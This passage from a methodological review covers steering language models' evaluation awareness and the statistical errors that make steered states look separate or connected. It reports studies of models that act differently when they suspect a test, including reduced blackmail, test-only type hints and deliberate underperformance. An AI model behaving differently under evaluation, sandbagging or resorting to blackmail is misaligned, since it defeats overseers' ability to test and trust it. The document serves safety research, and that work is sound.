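The shelf result is compatible with a link between awareness and blackmail. Steering with the "top shelf" vector increased talk of testing and reduced blackmail, as we would expect if awareness restrains the model and the vector happened to change awareness. But some vectors reduced talk of testing and also made blackmail less common among the answers that didn't mention a test, which doesn't fit that explanation. The effects also did not always increase steadily with steering strength. Smith reports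 that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real adaptation to tests, but wants more evidence.

### Belief, side effect or damage?

If this kind of steering changes a model's behaviour, the model may now take the situation for real use. The vector may also encode something else, such as formality, caution or fictionality, or the disturbance may have made the model worse at its task. Prompts that the model already takes for real use can help distinguish these explanations. A vector that acts only on the model's belief about whether it is being evaluated should change little on these prompts, because there is little suspicion left to remove.

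| Explanation | Test-like prompts | Prompts already taken for real use | Unrelated vectors with the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes it is in use | Behaviour changes | Little change | Little change |
| The vector carries caution or style | Behaviour changes | Similar change | Little change |
| The disturbance damages the model | Behaviour changes | Similar change | Similar change |

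The most useful measurement is therefore the difference between the first two columns, with the same harmful requests in both. A probe would have to confirm that the model represents those in the second column as real use, since the absence of remarks about being tested is not enough to show this.

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* uses a steering vector that represents more than its label suggests. The vector contrasts evaluation by an automated grader with evaluation by a human. The paper reports that steering in either direction slightly reduced accuracy on competition maths. When steered strongly away from automated grading, the model more often formatted its answer wrongly or gave no definite answer, and wrote warm, chatty prose about the problem instead. On 100 programming tasks, there was no significant difference between the two directions. In a discussion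 of the paper, one reader suggests that a Qwen model has learned to associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation. If so, the vector could change alignment without changing any belief about who does the grading.

A stronger test uses a model whose behaviour in real use is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often during tests than in real use. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model behave during tests as it would in real use. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply have encoded the new habit.

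Type hints have no obvious connection to caution or refusal, so losing them under steering is better evidence that the vector changes the model's belief about being evaluated than a rise in harmful compliance would be. But type hints are also typical of careful, formal code, so a vector that reduced formality might remove them too. Training a second model to write type hints only in real use would distinguish the two explanations. The same steering should add type hints to that model's code if it changes the belief, and remove them if it only makes the code less formal.

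*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* specifies its success criteria in advance. It uses test and non-test prompts with the same format, and measures whether steering changes how much a model deliberately underperforms. Accuracy must change by at least five percentage points in the predicted direction, the effect should grow with steering strength, and the vector must outperform 24 random directions of equal length. It has to beat all 24 to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is $1/25 = 0.04$. Given the GLM-5 result, some of those directions should come from unrelated sentences.

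Researchers can also test the effect of evaluation awareness without adding a vector, by inserting a remark about being tested into the model's reasoning and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Heidari and colleagues describe two conflicting results from this method. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such remarks had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that they increased refusals in Kimi K2.5. Neither result rules out an effect of awareness that the model never puts into words.

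### Models that resist steering

Side effects of steering can make separate states look connected, but a real connection can also go unnoticed if the model resists steering. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that larger models will be harder to steer towards false beliefs, including the belief that a test is real use. The post tests this by steering Gemma 3 models of different sizes towards calling the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at moderate steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two further questions, the range of usable strengths also narrowed as size increased among the three smaller models.

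This small experiment used one pair of words per question and tested for damage to the models with only five simple coding problems. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make a known fact hard to override. The author also accepts that the answer to "is this a test?" may be easier to change, because the model can only infer it. In the comments, a researcher who steers with a different method reports no clear limit across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

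The evidence on evaluation awareness itself is mixed. Steering increased Olmo3-7B's remarks about tests more than Olmo3-32B's at every stage of training, which fits the argument, although two models can't establish a trend. But Abdelnabi and Salem almost eliminated such remarks in QwQ, which also has 32 billion parameters. They edited weights across many layers, which may be harder for a model to undo than a vector added at one layer.

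*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a clearer case of failed steering. Adding a vector at a single layer changed the behavioural measure by at most 0.017 AUC in three models, although probes could detect the signal. The researchers used several layers at once for their main analyses. In the six-state study, the single-layer evaluation vectors of Li, Bai and colleagues lowered the score in two models when they should have raised it.

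Some models also recover after steering takes effect. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points to evidence of this in Llama 3.3 70B, which can return to its task after an irrelevant vector pushes it off topic. A researcher who scores only the final answer might conclude that the vector had no influence.

Steering can produce a false null result if later layers undo the change. Suppose lowering a model's evaluation awareness by one unit raises its compliance with harmful requests by 10 points. A researcher lowers it by one unit at layer 20, but later layers reverse 90% of the change, so compliance rises by only one point. With 200 prompts and a normal compliance rate of 20%, the standard error is about three points, so the researcher finds no effect. A probe at layer 20 still shows the full one-unit change, so awareness appears to have changed without affecting compliance.

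If the researcher measured evaluation awareness again at a later layer, they would find that only a tenth of the change remained. Dividing the change in compliance by the remaining change in awareness would give the true figure of 10 points per unit, provided that the vector affects compliance only through awareness and there is enough data to measure both changes. If the vector also weakens refusals directly, this calculation would greatly overstate the effect of awareness, because the later layers may cancel the change in awareness but not the direct effect on refusals.

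## Which statistical errors make states look separate when they may not be?

Errors in data analysis can make two states look separate even if the vectors and readouts are good. For example, researchers may compare significance levels instead of effects, or treat a failure to find cross-talk (where steering one state changes another's readout) as proof that there is none. Some standard remedies for false positives worsen the problem by making cross-talk harder to detect.

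### Comparing significance levels

Suppose a confidence vector raises stated confidence by 0.8 standard deviations and effort by 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.3. The p-values are about 0.008 and 0.18, so it is tempting to report that the vector affects confidence but not effort. But that claim is about the difference between the two effects, which is 0.4. If their errors are independent, its standard error is

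$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.42,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.35. The data are compatible with equal effects on both readouts.

Gelman described this mistake in *the difference* (2005) and published an article on it with Stern a year later. It can occur even when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they would ignore. The estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only 1.08 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.28).

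One error is to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference between them. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers could have made this error, and in 79 they did. In about a third of those 79, the missing test would probably have been significant anyway. One of the paper's invented examples closely resembles a cross-steering study. Damage to one brain area significantly affects memory and damage to two others does not, so the researcher concludes that the first area has a specific role.

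In a cross-steering study, both readouts usually come from the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}.$$

In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 would give a p-value of 0.035, and a correlation of −0.5 would give 0.44. Separate error bars can't distinguish these cases. The researcher should instead calculate the difference for each prompt and test the average difference.

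With two vectors, the usual test is for an interaction:

$$I = (\Delta_{CC} - \Delta_{CE}) - (\Delta_{EC} - \Delta_{EE})$$

Here $\Delta_{CE}$ is the effect of the confidence vector on effort, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A significant interaction is necessary for a double dissociation but not sufficient. In the earlier example, $I = 1.5$ even though one variable controlled both readouts. The confidence vector changed confidence by 0.8 and effort by 0.1, while the effort vector changed them by 1.2 and 2.0. A researcher should therefore also compare the two vectors within each column of the matrix, as Shallice's stricter definition requires.

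### Taking a null result as no effect

An off-target effect may be non-significant only because the study was small. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To have 80% power to detect a change in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with different questions in each condition, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

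questions per condition. For a change from 50% to 60%, this is roughly 390. With 16 questions per condition, the number in the six-state study's steering tests at 14B and 30B, the power would be about 9%.

Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the number needed. If steering changes 15% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, accuracy again rises by 10 points, but about 155 questions are enough to detect the rise.

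The minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 times the standard error for 80% power, is a quick check on any null result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports it for its null results. In one replication with a sample of 33, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, but the minimum detectable effect was 0.59, so the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than null.

To show that an effect is close to zero, a researcher needs an **equivalence test**. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and checks whether the data rule out larger effects in both directions. At the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the margin. Suppose the margin is ±0.2. An off-target effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.08 passes, since its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.18. The same effect with a standard error of 0.3 fails, even though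 it does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.87).

The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* instead calculates the smallest margin that each result would have passed, so it claims only to have excluded larger effects. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) set a margin of 10 percentage points in its protocol, but its records contain no outside reason for that number. The test compared success rates on 40 tasks under two set-ups. Two versions of the analysis gave differences of −10.0 and −9.6 points, and both failed. The second had a p-value of 0.47, which implies a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it would have passed with a margin of 20.

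A vector that does nothing would pass every off-target equivalence test. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) discusses a similar problem with language models that simulate human experiments. The equivalence test limits the chance of accepting a simulation that differs too much from humans. To limit the chance of accepting one that doesn't respond, the paper recommends adding a response control, which tests whether the model's output moves in the predicted direction. Similarly, a cross-steering study needs to show that each vector moves its own readout and that each readout responds to at least one vector.

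Equivalence tests can also provide evidence that two effects are connected. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, asked models multiple-choice questions, told them that other models disagreed and let them revise their answers. Hu then steered them along a direction for whether their first answer was correct. Steering changed how often they abandoned right answers and how often they fixed wrong ones. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, a preregistered equivalence test confirmed that the two changes differed by less than 0.05 at moderate steering strengths. Steering seems to have changed the models' general willingness to revise.

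This conclusion depends on how far the two rates moved. If each rate had changed by only 0.02, they would have passed the same test whether or not they were connected. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gap reached 0.07 and the effect on beneficial revisions was small. Hu therefore describes that result as consistent with joint movement but not as a clean equivalence test.

### Unequal strengths and unequal readouts

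Weak steering can seem to affect only one state because that state's readout is more sensitive than the other's. Suppose a single variable determines both confidence and effort, but changing it moves the confidence readout more than three times as far as the effort readout. Suppose also that the standard error is 0.2 in every cell.

| Steering strength | Change in confidence | Change in effort | p-value for effort |
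|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.3 | 0.13 |
| 2 | +2.0 | +0.6 | 0.003 |

A researcher who tested only the lower strength would report that the vector changes only confidence. Steering at the wrong layer can also make states look separate. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, steering towards joy at the layer where a probe worked best had no more effect than steering in a random direction, so a lack of off-target effects at that layer would not be evidence that the states are separate.

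Matching vectors by length does not solve this, because a model's output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match them by how much they disturb the model's output on neutral prompts. They measure this by KL divergence, the distance between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. For small pushes it is about

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

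where $c$ is the length of the push, $v$ is its direction and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for one vector as for another, the first needs only half the length to cause the same disturbance.

When steering strengths are matched by KL divergence on neutral prompts, the match depends on which prompts are chosen, as Luo and colleagues note. A vector for evaluation awareness might hardly affect ordinary text, and this method would then apply it very strongly. Matching the vectors by their effects on their own readouts is therefore safer, with the KL divergence reported as well.

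Even well-matched vectors can differ at other strengths. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency (how small a dose works) from its efficacy (how large its effect can get), and *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that a single ratio of steering effects can't identify both. A simple dose-response curve shows why:

$$E(d) = \frac{E_{\max}\, d}{d_{50} + d}$$

Here $d$ is the dose, $E_{\max}$ is the maximum effect and $d_{50}$ is the dose that produces half of it. A vector with $E_{\max} = 4$ and $d_{50} = 3$ and a vector with $E_{\max} = 2$ and $d_{50} = 1$ both have an effect of 1 at a dose of 1, but at a dose of 3 their effects are 2 and 1.5. Researchers should therefore compare on-target and off-target effects over a range of strengths, from barely detectable to just below where the output degrades.

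### Floors, ceilings and changes of scale

Whether two states interact can depend on the units of measurement. For example, a researcher might add a confidence vector at two levels of effort and measure accuracy.

| Effort | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| High | 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 0.41 |

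The confidence vector adds more percentage points when effort is low, so the states seem to interact, but its effect in log-odds is the same at both effort levels. Effects that are equal in percentage points can also differ in log-odds. For example, rises from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, but the second is three times as large in log-odds (1.21 against 0.41). A researcher could therefore report the same data as evidence for or against separate states, depending on the scale.

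Whether a vector's effect on answer length varies also depends on how the effect is measured. If the vector lengthens 400-token answers by 200 tokens and 1,000-token answers by 500, the increase differs in tokens but is 50% in both cases.

Floor and ceiling effects can also hide cross-talk, because a readout near its limit can move little further. The caps on the six-state scores can cause the same problem.

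Researchers should choose the scale before the experiment and select prompts on which every readout has room to rise or fall. They should also check whether the conclusion holds on another reasonable scale. The most robust interaction is a crossover, in which a vector raises a readout under one condition and lowers it under another, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the values can remove it.

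### Choosing the best setting and testing many cells

Suppose a researcher tries ten layers and five strengths, then reports the setting with the largest gap between the on-target and off-target effects. If the two effects are actually equal in all 50 settings and the results are independent, the largest gap will still average about 2.25 standard errors, which is enough to look significant. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias would be smaller. The researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer and strength on one set of prompts and testing on another.

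The same applies to probes. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, and chose the layer where each probe best separated a set of short texts. They warn that measuring the separation on the same texts therefore gives an optimistic result.

Testing many cells creates the opposite problem, because false alarms make separate states look connected. A six-by-six matrix has 30 off-target cells. If every true off-target effect is zero, tests at the 5% level produce 1.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 79% if the tests are independent.

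Correcting for multiple tests can make connected states look separate, because it makes real effects harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 30 tests an effect must reach 3.14 standard errors instead of 1.96. If steering one state has a true effect of 2.5 standard errors on another, that effect would be significant 71% of the time without the correction and 26% with it.

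*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a borderline case from steering an OLMo model in two opposite directions and recording a measure labelled "SOCIAL". At one of the lower strengths, the 95% intervals for both effects excluded zero, but after a Holm correction (a less strict relative of Bonferroni) both p-values were 0.055. It is reasonable not to claim an effect from this result, but the result doesn't show that the vector leaves the measure unchanged.

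Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when the claim is that all 30 effects are small, because all 30 tests must pass. But this takes much more data. If each test has a 90% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 30 pass only 4% of the time. For an 80% chance that all of them pass, each test needs a 99.3% chance.

### Treating related answers as independent

Twenty answers to each of 100 questions make 2,000 answers, but they contain much less information than answers to 2,000 different questions. If a share $\rho$ of the variance in the steering effect lies between questions, and there are $m$ answers per question, the effective sample size is

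$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 190 independent ones, so a standard error calculated as if all 2,000 were independent is too small by a factor of 3.2.

Treating answers as independent when they are not can produce a false finding of equivalence. Suppose the off-target effect is 0.05, its standard deviation is 1 and the equivalence margin is ±0.15. If the researcher treats all the answers as independent, the 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09, which is within the margin, so the effect passes the equivalence test. The correct interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, which extends beyond the margin, so the effect fails.

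Martorell and Bianchi had 8,000 responses from eight models, but these came from conversations on the same 100 topics with ten turns each. They used a mixed model, which estimates average effects while allowing each conversation and topic to differ:

$$y_{mkt} = a_m + b_m\,x_{mkt} + (d_m + D_{mk})\log t + C_{mk} + T_k + e_{mkt}$$

Here $y_{mkt}$ is model $m$'s rating of its own state on topic $k$ at turn $t$, and $x_{mkt}$ is the probe score. For each model, $a$ is the typical starting rating, $b$ is the association between rating and probe score, and $d$ is the drift over the conversation. The terms $C$ and $D$ let each conversation have its own level and drift, $T$ lets each topic have its own level, and $e$ is the residual. For quantities the regression doesn't estimate, the analysis resampled whole topics, which keeps related turns and models together.

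A study that uses five prompt templates for the same framing has only five observations of how wording matters. For a result to generalize to other wordings at the 5% significance level, it must therefore reach 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Small samples also need exact methods. If a model gets 16 out of 16 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 79% to 100%.

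### Missing random-direction controls

Adding any vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, and this disturbance can hide one state's effect on another. Suppose a confidence vector lowers effort by 0.5 standard deviations, but the disturbance from adding any vector of that size raises effort by 0.5. The two effects cancel, so the researcher sees no change and concludes that confidence doesn't affect effort. Comparing the confidence vector with random vectors of the same size would reveal the reduction, because the random vectors would raise effort by 0.5 and the confidence vector would not.

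In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered the "SOCIAL" measure by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and by 7.8 at another. The steering effects at those strengths were still large compared with the random direction (18 to 34 points). But the study used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

With many random directions, the researcher can calculate a p-value directly. If $k$ of $B$ random directions have at least as large an effect as the real vector, the p-value is

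$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

Martorell and Bianchi used 20 random directions in two of their models, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.048. Four of the eight vectors they checked this way had larger effects than all 20 random directions. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions of each of three kinds. After correcting for three comparisons, their smallest possible p-value was 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01, so they increased the number to 320.

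The results also show how much the type of random direction matters. Steering Qwen3-14B with a vector against sycophancy shifted its preference between two answers by 4.23 logits on average.

| Type of random direction | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
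| Rebuilt from the real prompt pairs with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector easily beat the completely random directions, but its p-value against the third type was 0.016, which missed the threshold. Swapping labels had not entirely removed the original concept from these vectors. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues don't think this invalidates the test, but they recommend publishing the cosines so that readers can see what the comparison could have detected. They also warn that failing to beat the random directions does not prove that a vector has no effect. Showing that an off-target cell has no effect still requires an equivalence test.

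*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a related control for probes, which is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. In standard probing analyses, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of others. If a probe for evaluation awareness works almost as well on an untrained network, it is probably detecting the words of the prompt.

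### Judges and ratings that mix up states

Many studies use a language model to grade the steered answers, and its errors can hide a vector's effect on a second state. Suppose a vector raises confidence by 1.0 and effort by 0.8, but the grading model underrates effort by 0.8 for every unit of confidence. The effort score then doesn't change, and the vector appears to affect only confidence.

Luo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against three human raters. Its macro-F1, a measure of agreement averaged over categories, was only 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore did not draw firm conclusions from its grades.

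Martorell and Bianchi asked a judge to compare two answers steered in opposite directions, and it picked the intended one 63% to 97% of the time. But for each steering vector, they asked the judge only about the state they had steered. A judge that chose the livelier answer could do well on both "happier" and "more interested". To rule this out, they would need to ask about all four states for every vector.

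A model's ratings of its own states can be just as unspecific. In the same study, a rating was more closely associated with the probe for the state being rated than with the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases. Asking for a rating also shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as did asking about the length of the previous response. Researchers should therefore ask about each state in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one question doesn't affect the answer to the next.

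### An analysis plan for four states

The following plan tests whether a researcher can separately steer evaluation awareness, confidence, effort and intentionality (here meaning keeping strictly to the task) in one reasoning model. The readouts do not share components.

| State | Readout |
|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Log-odds of "test" against "real use" when asked |
| Confidence | Stated chance that the answer is right, in log-odds |
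| Effort | Logarithm of the number of reasoning steps |
| Intentionality | Judge's rating of how closely the answer keeps to the task |

To prepare, the researcher uses 150 questions to choose a layer for each vector and adjust its strength until the vector moves its own readout by one standard deviation in each direction. The researcher leaves out questions with a readout near its floor or ceiling. People rate a set of answers in which the four states vary in every combination, and the judge must match their ratings for each state without being influenced by the other states.

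The experiment uses 450 new questions, with four answers per question in each condition. The researcher adds each vector in both directions at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the chosen strength. Each pair of vectors is also tested in all four combinations of direction. The other conditions are an unsteered one and, for each vector and direction, a control using random directions with the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. Some of the control vectors come from unrelated pairs of sentences. In total, there are 57 conditions and about 103,000 answers. Martorell and Bianchi ran about 290,000 measurements and generations in an estimated 225 GPU hours, though with much shorter answers.

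**Model.** The equation for readout $j$ on question $q$, in condition $c$ and sample $s$, is

$$y_{jqcs} = \mu_j + \theta_{jc} + u_{jq} + v_{jqc} + \varepsilon_{jqcs}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the unsteered average and $\theta_{jc}$ is the average effect of the condition. $u_{jq}$ allows baselines to differ between questions, $v_{jqc}$ allows responses to steering to differ between questions, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated answers. Each condition has its own effect, so the response to steering need not be linear.

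**Primary contrast.** This is the effect of a vector at the chosen strength minus the effect of its random controls:

$$\Delta_{jc} = \theta_{jc} - \theta_{j,\text{random}}$$

There are 8 on-target contrasts (four vectors in two directions) and 24 off-target ones. The researcher calculates their intervals by resampling whole questions.

Off-target effects must lie within a margin of ±0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the intended on-target effect. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 1 across questions, 450 questions give a standard error of 0.047. The chance of passing all 24 tests is then about 80%, assuming every true effect is zero and the tests are independent. A pilot study should check the assumed standard deviation.

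The results support separability only if every on-target effect is reliably above 0.5 in the intended direction and all 24 off-target intervals lie within the margin. If both conditions hold, each readout also responds more to its own vector than to any other. The table shows how to interpret a single off-target cell.

| Off-target effect | 90% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.02 to +0.18 | Probably not zero, but small enough to pass |
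| +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.24 | Undecided, more data needed |
| +0.45 | +0.37 to +0.53 | Evidence against separability |

If even one effect is reliably beyond the margin after a Holm correction for 24 tests, it counts against the claim that the researcher can steer all four states separately. If the confidence vector changes effort by 0.45 but the effort vector leaves confidence within the margin, confidence probably influences effort but not the reverse. If each vector changes the other's readout, the states may share a variable, and the results at the other steering strengths should show whether all the points lie on one curve.

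Turning on two vectors at once tests whether the states can be set independently. Each readout should change by the sum of the vectors' separate effects, to within 0.2. If confidence rises by 1.0 under its own vector but by only 0.4 when the effort vector is also on, the researcher can't set confidence and effort independently at those strengths, even if all 24 off-target cells passed.
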